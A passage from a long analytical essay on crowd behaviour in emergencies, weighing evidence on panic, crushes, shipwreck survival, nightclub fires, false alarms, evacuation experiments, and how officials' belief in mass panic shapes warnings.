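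That officer's description fits what usually kills people in a crush. The crowd engineer John Fruin attributed virtually all crowd deaths to compressive asphyxia, in which pressure on the chest stops a person from breathing. He also estimated that at about seven people per square metre, a crowd starts to behave almost like a fluid and individuals can no longer choose where they go. Lethal pressure can build without anyone pushing hard, because many people each lean slightly on the person in front and the forces add up over the rows. Those at the back feel little of the pressure they are helping to create.

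The 1943 disaster at Bethnal Green, a London underground station used as an air-raid shelter, has long been treated as the exceptional case in which panic did cause a crush. The siren sounded at 8:17 p.m. on 3 March, and some 1,500 people entered within ten minutes. A woman with a child fell near the bottom of a badly lit stairway that had uneven steps and no central handrail. The people behind fell on top of them, and 173 people died. The official inquiry blamed a loss of self-control after the crowd mistook British anti-aircraft rockets, fired at 8:27, for German bombs.

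Barr, Drury and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond 'stampedes'*, examined all 85 declassified transcripts from that inquiry. Only two of the 79 witnesses said they themselves had mistaken the rockets for bombs. Several police officers and others said the trouble started at or before 8:22, when no rockets had yet gone off. The man with the clearest view of the first fall noticed no surge beforehand. Families went in together and tried to protect their children.

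People at the top of the stairs kept coming for reasons that made sense to them. A crowd always formed at the entrance during a raid, so this one did not look like a warning. The wardens who might have stopped them were not at their posts. Shelter staff had shut people out before, and when the queue stopped, some people thought it was happening again and shouted at those ahead to hurry up. Barr and colleagues conclude that the crush required a dense crowd, a lack of information about the blockage, and people trying to get inside quickly, as everyone was supposed to do in a raid.

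The inquiry chose these witnesses, and many of them had reason to avoid blame. Barr and colleagues also accept that surges made the crush worse after it had started. The evidence supports their account of the first fall much better than their account of what followed. Bethnal Green was a flight crush, meaning that people were hurrying away from a real threat, and Barr and colleagues warn that their model may not apply to crushes where nobody is fleeing. Nobody was fleeing in the Cincinnati crush, or in the one at the 2010 Love Parade music festival in Duisburg, Germany, which Sieben and Seyfried (2023) reconstructed from witness statements.

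### Who survives a shipwreck

People on a sinking ship with too few lifeboats can sometimes decide who escapes, whereas hardly anyone in a crush can. Several economists have used passenger lists, which show who survived, to estimate how far people follow social norms when their lives are at stake.

In 2010, Bruno Frey, David Savage and Benno Torgler compared who survived the sinking of two liners. The Titanic took 2 hours 40 minutes to sink in 1912, and women and children survived at much higher rates than men. The Lusitania sank within 18 minutes after a German submarine torpedoed it in 1915, and people aged 16 to 35 were more likely to survive. The economists argued that an impulse towards selfish flight dominates at first, and that social norms return if there is enough time. If they are right, evidence from slow disasters is a poor guide to behaviour in a nightclub fire, which is over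 much sooner than either sinking.

But the two ships differed in more than how fast they sank. The Lusitania tilted so sharply that its crew could launch only a few lifeboats, and many people ended up in the cold sea. Young adults would have been more likely to survive there however well everyone behaved. On the Titanic, officers enforced an order to load women and children first, so the survival rates partly reflect obedience, or the officers' control of the boats, rather than norms that returned with time.

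Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson studied a wider sample in 2012, covering 18 shipwrecks over three centuries and more than 15,000 people. They found that women survived at about half the rate of men, and that crew survived at a higher rate than passengers. The Titanic was unusual, and they concluded that "every man for himself" described most of the wrecks better than "women and children first". They found no link between how long a ship took to sink and how well women fared, which counts against Frey, Savage and Torgler's explanation, though a modest link would be easy to miss with only 18 ships. Women did fare better when the captain ordered that they go first.

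These survival rates cannot show how much people competed. Women in many of these wrecks were less likely to be able to swim and wore heavier clothes, while crew members knew the ship and were often already on deck. These differences would produce the same gaps even if nobody competed, but they are unlikely to explain every gap. The Arctic, one of the ships in the sample, was a clear case of competitive flight. When it sank in 1854, crew members responsible for the passengers took places in the lifeboats while passengers were still aboard, and no woman or child survived.

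Some passengers also reported competition for lifeboats on the Costa Concordia, a cruise ship that ran aground off Italy in January 2012 with more than 4,000 people aboard, 32 of whom died. Bartolucci, Casareale and Drury studied cooperation and competition among the passengers, and Barr and colleagues cite that study as evidence that the uncontrolled competition predicted by panic theory is rare in real emergencies. Such competition may well be rare among passengers, but a few who push their way into a lifeboat can do much more harm than a few who push in a stairwell, because a lifeboat holds a fixed number of people.

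### Why larger and closer groups lost more people

The best-known statistical finding about the two nightclub fires, that people in larger groups were more likely to die, also comes from survival figures and needs the same caution. Feinberg and Johnson found a correlation of 0.791 between group size and the likelihood of dying at the Beverly Hills Supper Club. Aguirre gives 0.86 for the same relationship at the Station. El-Tawil and colleagues, including Aguirre, give 0.86 for injury and 0.70 for the mean number of deaths, so at least one of the two Station accounts is probably mistaken.

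A correlation of 0.8 between averages can arise even when group size made little difference to each person's risk. Averaging removes most of the variation between individuals, so correlations between averages are usually much higher than correlations between individuals. Suppose the death rate rose by the same amount with each additional member, from 10% in pairs to 14% in groups of eight. The correlation between group size and death rate would be 1, although the risk in the largest groups was only four percentage points higher than in pairs.

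The figures for the Station show a second problem with counting deaths per group. The middle column gives the averages that El-Tawil and colleagues report, and the last column divides them by group size.

| People in the group | Mean deaths per group | Share of members who died |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.53 | 13% |
| 5 | 1.56 | 31% |
| 6 | 0.67 | 11% |
| 7 | 3.00 | 43% |
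| 8 | 2.50 | 31% |
| 9 or more | 3.41 | at most 38% |

Deaths per group would rise with size even if everyone in the building had run the same risk, because a group of eight has four times as many members as a couple. Across these eight rows, group size has a correlation of about 0.88 with deaths per group and about 0.63 with the share of members who died, if the last row counts as groups of nine. The shares are also erratic. People in groups of six died less often than people in pairs, presumably because there were so few groups of that size that deaths in one group could change the average.

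People in large groups probably still died at a higher rate than people in small ones. Death rates calculated from El-Tawil and colleagues' counts of people in groups of each size are roughly 30% for groups of five or more and a little under 20% for groups of two to four. Aguirre adds that people who had come alone took some of the shortest routes out and had the lowest death rate. Large groups may also have stood in worse places, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of belonging to one.

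Aguirre, Torres and colleagues (2011) tried to separate some of these influences, using police, state and newspaper records on 179 groups at the Station. They modelled the number of dead and injured in each group using how far apart its members were when the fire started, how many intimate relationships it contained, how well its members knew the club, and how long their routes out were. Distance and intimacy may matter because people who are separated from those they are close to spend time searching for them.

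The layout that evening made searching especially dangerous. Many of the women were near the stage, waiting for the show, while the men they had come with were at the bar. When the fire started, they set off in opposite directions to find each other. Mawson predicts the most intense flight when danger is severe and attachment figures are out of reach, as they were here, and many people did move towards their partners rather than simply away from the fire. El-Tawil and colleagues describe clusters of people forming in the middle of the building where the two groups met. Searching delayed people's own escape and blocked strangers who were heading for the doors.

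Something similar seems to have happened at the Beverly Hills. Benjamin Cornwell found in 2003 that bigger groups there spent longer looking for their members, and that closer ties within a group raised the chance of dying. *Network Structure in Small Groups and Survival in Disasters* (2021) refines this with data on 303 parties, totalling 746 people, from the room where most of the deaths occurred. Death rates were significantly lower in parties that could split up while keeping their strongest bonds intact. Two couples who are friends, for example, can separate at a blocked aisle without anyone leaving their partner, but two parents with two children cannot split up without breaking a close bond. The obligation to stay together therefore seems to matter more than the number of people in the party.

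El-Tawil and colleagues also simulated the Station fire. With every social tie active, an average of 105 simulated people died, close to the real toll of 100. When everyone ignored their companions and left alone, 45 died. The difference is weak evidence of how many people died because of their social ties, since it depends on the researchers' assumptions about searching and waiting, and they had adjusted the model to resemble the fire. The simulation does show that loyalty alone could account for a large share of the deaths, with no selfish behaviour in the model.

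Many survivors of the Beverly Hills fire got out because an employee came back for them, and people at the Station pulled others through the windows. But cooperative behaviour can also be deadly, and an evacuation plan that treats it as harmless will overlook some of the people most at risk. A man at the Station who left the bar to look for his wife near the stage was behaving as most disaster research would predict, but he was walking towards the fire and against the flow of people trying to get out.

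## What cameras, false alarms and experiments show

Most of what researchers know about how people behaved in the Station and Beverly Hills fires comes from survivors' accounts. Cameras, false alarms and experiments each avoid some of the limits of those accounts. Video records the first seconds as they happen. Nearly everyone who flees a false alarm survives and can explain why they fled. In an experiment, researchers can change one thing at a time, such as the reward for getting out first. But with a few exceptions, nobody in these studies was in mortal danger, and the people in the experiments knew they were safe.

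### Forty passengers in a train carriage

On 26 September 2017, a phone charger overheated and exploded on a London Underground train at Tower Hill station, starting a small fire. In *Evacuation Behavior in a Subway Train Emergency*, Philpot and Levine (2022) used video of 40 passengers in the same carriage to code what they did first, how they treated each other, who ran and which exit they chose.

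Their first actions varied. The University of Sussex's *Public behaviour in response to perceived hostile threats*, a guide for emergency planners, reports that 22.6% ran, 18.9% walked, 16.2% picked up something that was out of reach, 13.5% stayed and watched, and 13.5% let others past. (These percentages fit 37 people rather than 40. If there were 37, the 22.6% should probably be 21.6%, or eight people.) Antisocial acts were rare. People stepped aside or pulled in their arms to make room, and almost everyone queued to get out. Afterwards, some passengers checked on others or asked where to find a fire extinguisher.

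Most passengers left by the exit furthest from the explosion, even when another exit was closer to them. The guide attributes this to social influence, because earlier research had found that people usually take the closest familiar exit. But passengers who simply wanted to keep away from the fire would have made the same choice.

Because this study uses video, it doesn't depend on what passengers remember or whether they leave out a shove. That makes it better evidence about the first seconds than any interview. But it covers only one carriage and one small fire, in which the queue moved, so it can't show what the same 40 people would have done at a jammed door.

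### Counting scenes and counting people

*Evacuation behaviors and emergency communications* (van der Wal, Robinson and colleagues, 2021) covers a much larger collection of 126 publicly available videos of 107 incidents, including fires, attacks, storms and a sinking ship. The researchers looked for three kinds of risky behaviour. Someone was filming instead of leaving in 56% of the videos, someone was running in 48%, and people responded late in 35%. "Late" usually meant that it took at least 30 seconds from the first sign of trouble for more than half of the people in view to set off. For an individual, engineers call this interval the pre-movement time. The researchers also counted visible reasons for delay, such as picking up belongings, waiting for another adult or getting stuck in congestion.

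The filming figure reflects the sample more than it reflects crowd behaviour, because visitors, evacuees, bystanders and vloggers shot 83% of the videos. People who left at once did not make any. The researchers also excluded videos of crowd collapses, where competition for space would have been easiest to see.

They then compared behaviour with the messages people received. Delay was less common when staff guided people to the exits and more common when an alarm was sounding. Running was less common with any kind of message than with none. These are associations in videos that people chose to upload. The alarm itself may not have slowed anyone down, because alarms often sound where nobody can see a fire, and people who can't see one have less reason to hurry.

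One video study seems to contradict Tower Hill. Bernardini and Quagliarini examined 39 videos from eight terror-related incidents in Europe. According to the University of Sussex guide, they found helpful behaviour, such as passing on information, in 58% of scenes and selfish or competitive behaviour in 40%, which on its face is far from rare.

But the percentage of scenes that contain a behaviour doesn't give the rate per person, which anyone modelling a crowd needs. Suppose that a scene shows 50 people and that each of them, independently, has a 1% chance of shoving somebody. At least one shove will then occur in 1 − 0.99^50 of such scenes, or about 39%. Selfish behaviour can therefore appear in two scenes out of five and still be rare among individuals. Likewise, 58% of such scenes would contain a helper even if fewer than 2% of people helped.

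Some footage does show people whose lives were in danger. *Spontaneous public response to a marauding knife attack* (Au-Yeung, 2023) used CCTV from the 2015 attack at Leytonstone, another Underground station, and found that passengers coordinated with each other. In such attacks, members of the public have also defended others, given first aid, recruited helpers and tried to negotiate, according to the University of Sussex guide. Not everyone ran for the exit, but several people together can confront a knife attacker, which they can't do with smoke.

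Levine (2025) argues in *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* that older research could never completely refute the idea of panic, because it always relied on self-report or an investigator's judgement. He thinks video has now helped to refute it. He cites a systematic review by Philpot and colleagues in which the most common behaviours were helping, seeking shelter, seeking information and moving with others, while antisocial acts and expressions of panic were extremely rare.

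Levine, who co-wrote the Tower Hill study, is persuasive about typical behaviour, but "bury" seems too strong for a packed doorway. A person whose arms are pinned can't hold up a phone, and smoke soon blocks a fixed camera's view, so footage is likely to be scarcest where panic flight is most plausible.

### False alarms in Britain and Turin

False alarms come closer to a natural experiment. People believe that someone is trying to kill them, and because there is no attacker, researchers can interview them later. Barr, Drury and Choudhury (2022), in *Understanding collective flight responses to (mis)perceived hostile threats in Britain 2010-2019*, searched a decade of news reports and found 126 such incidents. People ran in only 26 of them. False alarms in which nobody runs rarely make the news, so the true share is probably even lower.

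Fewer than half of those 26 incidents involved any reported pushing, trampling or similar competitive behaviour. In total, 19 recorded injuries came from people fleeing, and 47 from the fights, exploding batteries and other events that made them flee. News articles mentioned running, screaming and pushing more often than the videos showed them. The cameras may have missed the worst moments, but journalists also had a reason to emphasise those moments.

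Mistaken flight can kill, and the British figures don't show otherwise. In June 2017, robbers used a stinging spray in a crowd that had gathered in Turin to watch a football match. People mistook the sound for gunshots and fled. Three people died and more than a thousand were hurt.

### Oxford Street

The largest British case began at about 16:35 on 24 November 2017, the busiest shopping day of the year, when two men fought on a crowded platform at Oxford Circus station in London. Some passengers thought they heard gunshots. Someone pressed an emergency button, and an evacuation announcement played. Police received about 600 reports of gunfire and sent armed officers. People in the street saw others running out of the station and ran too, and the running eventually spread to Marble Arch, 0.8 miles away. No shots had been fired, and the police called off their response at 18:04. Sixteen people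 needed medical attention, one of them at a major trauma centre for leg injuries.

For *Explaining a Collective False Alarm*, Barr, Drury and colleagues (2024) interviewed 39 people who had been there and compared their accounts with 34 videos, 59 news articles and 57 social media posts. Twenty of the 39 said they had run and 14 said they had hidden. The University of Sussex guide, which uses the same interviews, implies that 18 hid, 11 of whom were already indoors. Only four had heard what they took for gunshots. About half first noticed trouble when they saw other people running. One woman saw a stranger's terrified face, turned round and ran, without knowing what the stranger was running from.

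Barr and colleagues prefer to explain this by social appraisal, in which people treat someone else's emotion as information about the situation they share, although it sounds like McDougall's theatre, where frightened faces directly excite fear in whoever sees them. The reaction to the police fits social appraisal better. Armed officers rushing towards the station convinced people that an attack was under way, and those people moved off or hid. If they had simply caught the behaviour around them, they would have copied the officers too.

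Not everyone ran at the first sign of trouble, either. One man was still asking what was going on after a stranger had told him to run for his life because there were people with guns. Two others watched several groups run past before running too. Britain had had five terrorist attacks that year. Of the 39 interviewees, 36 knew about recent attacks there, and 26 of them brought up the subject unprompted.

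Still, it is hard to separate appraisal from contagion when someone reacts within a second or two, as did a man who described being "swept up" by a wave of people. The interviews took place in 2022, more than four years later, and people had good reason to describe a mistaken flight as a considered decision. The researchers also turned away three volunteers after a mental health screening, to avoid causing them distress, so the sample may lean slightly towards people who had coped well.

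Experiments with an animated shopping street give the appraisal account some independent support. In the first series, described in the University of Sussex guide, about 1,000 people watched the animation and heard a loud noise partway through. They saw more threat, and were more inclined to run, if the crowd on the screen ran from the noise than if it took no notice. They chose to run from a noise that resembled a gunshot whatever the crowd did, but from an ambiguous noise only if the crowd was running. In a second series, about 1,200 people steered a figure through the street, and they headed for safety more if the fleeing crowd belonged to a group they identified with. Participants never had to physically run, but the pattern is what one would expect if people use a running crowd to decide whether an ambiguous noise means danger.

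### Why it can make sense to run from nothing

Whether it was reasonable to run from a false alarm depends on the evidence people had at the time. Let *p* be the probability, given what a shopper can see, that an attack is happening. Let *L* be the harm that running would avoid in a real attack, and *c* the harm that running would cause if there were no attack. Running is the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*. If *L* is a thousand times *c*, the shopper should run once *p* passes roughly one in a thousand, so running can be right even for someone who thinks an attack is very unlikely.

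By that standard, people wait surprisingly long to leave a building. Most want evidence that the chance of danger is far higher than one in a thousand before they go.

The evidence on Oxford Street was also weaker than it looked. If two hundred people are all running because of one person's mistake, they provide no more evidence than that one person, and a shopper who sees them has no way of knowing this. The police came because members of the public had called them, and seeing the police arrive then persuaded more people that there was danger. The calculation also leaves out the harm to other people. Each runner might knock someone over, and each becomes false evidence for whoever is watching. A crowd can therefore flee dangerously and needlessly even though each person in it has acted sensibly.

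That rebuts the claim that people acted irrationally, but it does not show how they treated each other, which is what the strict definition of panic flight is about.

### Why so little helping?

The evidence from Oxford Street is mixed, with people both pushing and helping one another. Six interviewees mentioned pushing, mostly at doorways, and one said someone had been trampled. Video from Bond Street station shows people shoving, and some tried to escape down an escalator that was going up. Elsewhere, people picked up strangers who had fallen. Shop workers let crowds in and comforted them, although some worried that an attacker might be among them. Several pubs enforced their usual capacity limits and shut everyone else out.

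Barr and colleagues conclude that helping was sporadic, and less common than researchers have found in several real attacks. They attribute this to the lack of a shared social identity like the one Drury found among survivors of the London bombings. On Oxford Street nobody knew where the danger was, some people ran towards the station and others away from it, and any stranger might have been the attacker. Interviewees described feeling part of a group only in places like shop basements, where strangers had sheltered together.

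The patchy helping fits the theory, which implies that helping should be uneven when people have no sense of a common fate. But the interviewers did not ask directly about shared identity. Helping may also have been patchy because few people needed it. A bombed train is full of injured people, whereas most people on Oxford Street needed only to know what was going on.

On 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false official warning that a ballistic missile was on its way, and officials took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. A study by DeYoung and colleagues, cited in the University of Sussex guide, found that people looked for further information and other signs of the threat, much as they do in real emergencies. They did this even though the warning was explicit and official, which gave them far less reason for doubt than the shoppers in London had. This is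 good evidence that even a direct warning doesn't set off automatic flight. It can't show whether people would have competed to escape, because they were spread over several islands and had no common exit.

### Mintz's bottle

In 1951 the psychologist Alexander Mintz tested whether people can jam an exit without panicking. Each student in a group held a string tied to a cone inside a glass bottle. Only one cone at a time could fit through the neck. Water rose from the bottom, and each student had to pull out their cone before it got wet. Everyone had enough time if they took turns.

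When Mintz gave individuals a small reward for a dry cone and fined them for a wet one, the cones often jammed in the neck of the bottle. When no money was at stake, there were no serious jams. In some trials, accomplices shouted and tried to excite the group, but this made little difference. If the spreading fear McDougall described had caused the jams, the shouting should have mattered more than the money.

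Mintz's explanation was that cooperation pays only for as long as other people cooperate. Suppose that a dry cone is worth 1. While the others take turns, a student who waits gets 1, and a student who rushes gets *s*, a little less than 1, because rushing might cause a jam. Once the others have started to rush, waiting gets nothing and rushing gets *r*, a small chance of success. If *q* is the probability that the others will keep taking turns, waiting is the better choice only when

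*q* > *r* / (*r* + 1 − *s*).

With *s* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.2 (values chosen only for illustration), the threshold is two-thirds. A student who would happily cooperate should start pulling once the chance that the others will wait drops below that. One impatient person at the front can lower everyone's confidence at once, and order may then collapse even though no one was frightened or especially selfish.

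This gives people who believe that crowds panic a reason to push early, so the disaster myth could help cause the behaviour it describes. Mintz did not measure this effect, which is inferred from the payoffs, but the possibility is a good reason not to tell a crowd that people are panicking.

*Patterns of cooperation during collective emergencies in the help-or-escape social dilemma* (Moussaïd and Trauernicht, 2016) cites the experiment as evidence that individual calculations of cost and benefit lead to jams at bottlenecks. The experiment shows that they can, but not how often they do in a fire, because the students had no spouse or child holding the next string and a jam did nobody any physical harm. Johnson found no support for this kind of unregulated competition at the Beverly Hills Supper Club, where such ties seem to have restrained people.

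### Helping at a price

Drury and colleagues put some of those social influences back with a virtual fire in a London Underground station. According to Scientific American, participants could push others aside to get out faster or stop to help people affected by the fumes, which slowed their own escape. The University of Sussex's *Effects of social identity on responses to mass emergency evacuation* gives the project's starting hypothesis that people would help more if they shared an identity with the crowd, and that the selfishness associated with mass panic might appear if they didn't.

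Participants who identified strongly with the crowd helped more and pushed less, which fitted the hypothesis. However, some of the experiments used familiar groups such as football fans to create the shared identity, and people have stereotypes about how members of such groups behave. The other people in the crowd were also figures on a screen, so participants hurt nobody by pushing and lost only a few seconds of a game by helping.

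In Moussaïd and Trauernicht's help-or-escape game, participants played with real people for real money. A player's chance of success started at 100% and fell linearly to zero by the end of the game, so leaving at once was safest. Eight other participants were waiting, each with a 10% chance of success. Helping one of them raised that person's chance to 60% and lowered the helper's by 10 percentage points. There was no reward for helping.

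The 104 players first played five rounds of a relaxed version, in which they had 60 seconds to catch an imaginary train and win €1. They then played five rounds of an emergency version, in which they had 15 seconds to escape a collapsing station and lost €4 if they failed. Players helped an average of 3.71 people in the relaxed version and 3.11 in the emergency version. On its own, this drop could suggest that pressure made players slightly more selfish.

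But they had given up almost exactly the same share of their own chance of success, 42.8% in the relaxed version and 43.1% in the emergency. The difference came from the time they spent thinking and moving the mouse. In the relaxed version this took about 3.5 seconds and used up 6% of their chances. In the emergency they cut it to 1.8 seconds, but the clock ran four times as fast, so they lost 12%. They were as willing to help as before but had less time to do it. In money they were more generous, since giving up 43 percentage points costs an average of about €1.72 when the penalty is €4, and about 43 cents when the prize is €1.

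Players tended to stop helping when their own chance had fallen to about 60%, which matched the chance of the people they had helped. Moussaïd and Trauernicht interpret this as a rule of fairness, but the match could be a coincidence because they used 60% in both versions. Repeating the experiment with the helped players' chance set at 40% or 80% would settle the question. The fixed order of the rounds is another weakness, because players had already got into the habit of helping before the emergency rounds began.

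A standard test of concern for others classified 77 of the 104 players as prosocial and 26 as individualistic. Although the average stayed stable, the prosocial players became more cooperative in the emergency rounds and the individualists became more selfish. This widening gap may matter more than the average at an exit, because a doorway can jam even if three-quarters of the people approaching it are behaving well.

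How much people help also seems to depend on whether they can get away. Moussaïd and Trauernicht mention a virtual evacuation in which fewer participants behaved altruistically as helping required a greater sacrifice. According to the University of Sussex guide, Dezecache and colleagues found something similar when they interviewed 32 survivors of the 2015 attack on the Bataclan theatre in Paris. Supportive acts were common, but people were less likely to help if they could escape. This is worrying for rooms where an exit is open but about to close.

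The game and the bottle experiment seem to give conflicting pictures of human nature because they test different things. The game measures generosity, since nobody can get in the player's way. In the bottle experiment, anyone can block everyone else, so it measures trust. The same person might therefore stop to help three strangers along a corridor and then shove at the door.

### What people say they did, and what they say they would do

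A fire drill can show how people behave in a real building, but only if someone records what they do. *Avoid All the Competitive Ones* (Kim, Song and Nie, 2026) analyses answers from 124 of the 127 adults who took part in a routine drill at a lifelong education institution near Seoul. When the alarm sounded, people left five rooms and went to a lift that could hold 30, which took them down three floors. While they waited for it, they could hold the door, give up a place or push in.

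Participants filled in a questionnaire afterwards about how helpful they had been, but the researchers did not count how many people behaved in these ways. People with favourable attitudes to helping reported more helpful behaviour (correlation 0.488). Those who scored high on a scale of excessive competitiveness reported slightly less, but the simple correlation (−0.135) was not statistically significant, and the link became significant only after the researchers allowed for the other traits.

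People who agree that helping is good will probably also remember having helped, so part of the correlation may only reflect consistency in how people answer questionnaires. The organisers had also advised close acquaintances not to leave together, which was a sensible way to study helping between strangers but removed the affiliative behaviour that shaped who survived the nightclub fires. Kim and colleagues say that their findings concern self-reported responses in a drill and should not be treated as evidence of how people behave in an emergency.

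The most pessimistic recent figure comes from a survey about a hypothetical emergency. For *Visitor responses to emergency evacuation* (Akbarzadeh, Moshashaei and colleagues, 2025), interviewers asked 749 visitors to the Grand Bazaar in Tabriz, Iran, how likely they would be to do various things in an emergency, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Only 8.4% showed a strong willingness to help others, while 44.2%, in the paper's words, "reported engaging in competitive behaviours" such as pushing. The paper describes its data as real-world, but there was no evacuation, and these percentages reflect what visitors said they would do.

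The 8.4% figure also covers only the top category. Another 24.8% said they would be "likely" to help, which brings the total to 33.2%. The reported 66.8% who were unwilling to help includes the 25.9% who gave a neutral answer. Only 40.9% called helping unlikely or very unlikely. The headline figure of 44.2% for pushing doesn't match the response counts either. They show that 37.8% thought they were likely or very likely to push, while 48.8% thought it unlikely.

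| Stated likelihood in Tabriz | Helping other people | Pushing others |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16.2% | 29.2% |
| Unlikely | 24.7% | 19.6% |
| Neutral | 25.9% | 13.4% |
| Likely | 24.8% | 22.4% |
| Very likely | 8.4% | 15.4% |

Some of the other answers are difficult to interpret. For example, 77.8% of respondents said they were unlikely to take the least crowded exit. The paper describes this in one place as reluctance to use quiet exits, but in a summary table as a preference for avoiding crowded ones, which is the opposite. *Self-reported likely behaviour of rail passengers during an emergency evacuation*, a similar survey of 301 passengers in Kuala Lumpur, has a title that describes this kind of evidence more accurately.

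Stated intentions have some value as evidence. Telling an interviewer that one would push takes some candour, so the 37.8% may even understate how many visitors expect to do so. But people who have never been in a fire have to imagine one, and many will have drawn on films. The survey can't overturn the evidence from footage of people leaving a burning carriage, although a packed bazaar with narrow lanes might empty differently. Akbarzadeh and colleagues could have learned something more useful by asking visitors how many of the people around them they expected to push, because in Mintz's bottle experiment that expectation determines whether it makes sense to wait.

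## How warnings and instructions change behaviour

Officials who expect a crowd to panic may hold back a warning about a fire. People then learn about the fire later, when smoke is already closing off their exits, which is when disaster researchers think panic flight is most likely. Officials' belief in mass panic could therefore help cause it.

The belief that crowds panic can affect a crowd's behaviour only if it changes what officials say or do, and the crowd responds to that change. Field trials have tested how messages affect crowds, but hardly anyone has tested how the belief affects officials.

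### Who believes in mass panic

Drury, Novelli and Stott, in *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies* (2013), surveyed 448 people in the United Kingdom: 115 police officers, 120 football stewards, 46 civilian safety professionals such as emergency planners, 78 students and 89 other members of the public. Respondents rated statements on a seven-point scale, with 4 as neutral. The results are average scores, so they show how strongly each group agreed but not how many of its members believed in panic.

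| Average agreement | Police | Safety professionals | Stewards | Public | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds panic in emergencies | 4.07 | 3.86 | 5.77 | 5.30 | 5.42 |
| Contagion affects crowds | 5.30 | 5.32 | 5.64 | 5.85 | 5.78 |
| People in crowds act selfishly | 3.51 | 3.66 | 4.01 | 4.39 | 3.48 |
| Survivors help one another | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.67 | 4.91 | 5.00 |
| Authorities should restrict information | 2.76 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 3.47 | 3.38 |
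| Emergencies call for coercion | 3.95 | 4.02 | 5.63 | 4.89 | 4.26 |

The police and the safety professionals were neutral on whether crowds panic. The stewards agreed most strongly that they do, which matters because stewards are the most likely to be at an exit in an emergency.

But most of these people do not seem to have meant panic flight. The closest statement to it in the survey was that crowd members act selfishly. Only the general public agreed with that on average, while the police and the students disagreed. Every group thought survivors help one another. A steward can hold all these views if "panic" means fear and confusion. The contagion questions also included the statement that false rumours spread easily through a crowd, which anyone on Oxford Street in November 2017 would have good reason to believe. The survey shows that many people expect crowds to be frightened and irrational,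 but far fewer expect them to be ruthless.

Of the respondents, 183 said whether they had been in an emergency, and this made no difference to any of their answers. That is a little surprising, since watching an orderly evacuation might lead someone to doubt the myth of mass panic. Perhaps people who expect panic remember one person screaming better than they remember everyone who stayed calm.

Belief in disaster myths also varies between countries. *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making* (Alkalai Tavori, Marciano and Adini, 2026) cites an Israeli study in which police, ambulance and fire crews believed some myths more strongly than the public did. In Japan, many people expect crime to rise after a disaster, but fewer expect panic.

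### What believers want to do

In the British survey, people who believed more strongly in mass panic were more supportive of restricting information. The belief accounted for 19% of the variation in support for such restrictions. These people were also more supportive of leaving the response entirely to experts. Belief in a different myth, that disasters lead to disorder, accounted for 23% of the variation in support for coercion.

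These links are weaker evidence than they look. Every group on average opposed restricting information, so many of the strongest believers in panic may only have opposed it less. Drury and colleagues also pooled all five groups for this analysis. Stewards scored higher than police on both belief in panic and support for secrecy, which would produce some correlation even if belief made no difference within either occupation. One of the two statements about coercion began with "the tendency of crowds to panic", so anyone who rejected panic would have found it hard to agree. The questionnaire also measured preferences, which may differ from the decisions people make in a control room.

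There is even less evidence about real decisions. Alkalai Tavori and colleagues assessed 859 sources on disaster myths and first responders and included 21 in their review, 14 of which discussed the panic myth. Thirteen of the 21 were theoretical papers and six were qualitative studies. Only one, the British survey, had tested whether operational staff's belief in the myths is related to the responses they prefer. The reviewers found no study of whether people who reject the myths act differently in practice.

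They nonetheless conclude that the myths significantly influence decisions, with tangible consequences for life-saving work. Their sources don't support a conclusion that strong. The review only included sources that examined or discussed how myths influence the response to disasters, so it is unsurprising that all 21 describe such an influence. If officials somewhere feared panic and issued a prompt warning anyway, probably nobody wrote a paper about it. The claim that believing in panic makes officials respond badly is plausible, but it rests almost entirely on case histories and argument.

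### Late warnings and code words

In *Images of Disaster Behavior*, Quarantelli and Dynes (1971) explained how a belief in panic could lead a sensible official to delay a warning. The flood or fire may not come, but the official thinks a warning is certain to cause panic, so it seems best to wait until the danger is almost certain.

An official deciding whether to warn people of a danger faces a choice similar to the one shoppers on Oxford Street faced about whether to run. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *B* the harm that a warning would prevent if it is, and *K* the harm the official expects from panic. Warning people is the better choice when *pB* is greater than *K*, which means *p* is greater than *K*/*B*. If panic would do 1% as much harm as a timely warning would prevent, the official should warn people once the danger is more than 1% likely. An official who puts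 the figure at 50% will wait until the danger is more likely than not. During the wait, people have less time left to escape, so *B* shrinks, *K*/*B* rises and the official needs even more certainty. An official who greatly overestimates *K* may never warn anyone.

An alarm can itself cause harm by sending people rushing to the exits, as the deadly false alarm in Turin showed. But delaying a warning can also increase this harm, because people who hear it late have less time to leave and will crowd the exits.

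Warnings usually prompt fewer people to flee than officials fear. Before Hurricane Carla reached the American coast in 1961, officials ran an intensive warning campaign, and 52% of the population had more than four days' notice. According to Quarantelli and Dynes, about 35% still stayed in their own homes and another 22% stayed elsewhere in their communities. When two hurricanes hit a New England city in quick succession, only 4% of its inhabitants left each time, though some of those who stayed may have been right to do so.

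Some event stewards and building managers use code phrases such as "Inspector Sands" to tell each other about a fire without alerting the public. This can be reasonable for a minute or so while someone checks a detector that often gives false alarms. But if there is a fire, everyone loses that minute, and the delay is most dangerous for people who then spend several more minutes looking for their friends. The harm from code words is an inference from the value of the lost time.

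After the radiation leak at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, the Japanese government delayed publishing forecasts of where the radiation would spread. It gave fear of panic as its reason, and in May it apologised. Alkalai Tavori and colleagues say the delay endangered residents. This case is better evidence of motive than most because the government stated its reason, although fear of panic may also be a convenient excuse for officials who don't want to release information.

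### Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina struck the US Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, and much of New Orleans flooded when its levees failed. *Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006) examined coverage in three newspapers over the next two weeks. Reporters described armed gangs roaming the city. News organisations also repeated rumours, which later proved groundless, of multiple murders and child rape in the Superdome, a stadium used as a shelter.

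Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, at first made search and rescue the top priority. Within three days of Hurricane Katrina, she and the mayor of New Orleans ordered officers to pursue lawbreakers instead. Blanco warned that National Guard troops had arrived with M-16 rifles that were "locked and loaded". About a thousand military police stormed the city's convention centre, searched hundreds of evacuees for guns, drugs and alcohol, and sent them back inside to wait for buses. By 13 September, more than 72,000 troops had deployed, the most for any natural disaster in US history.

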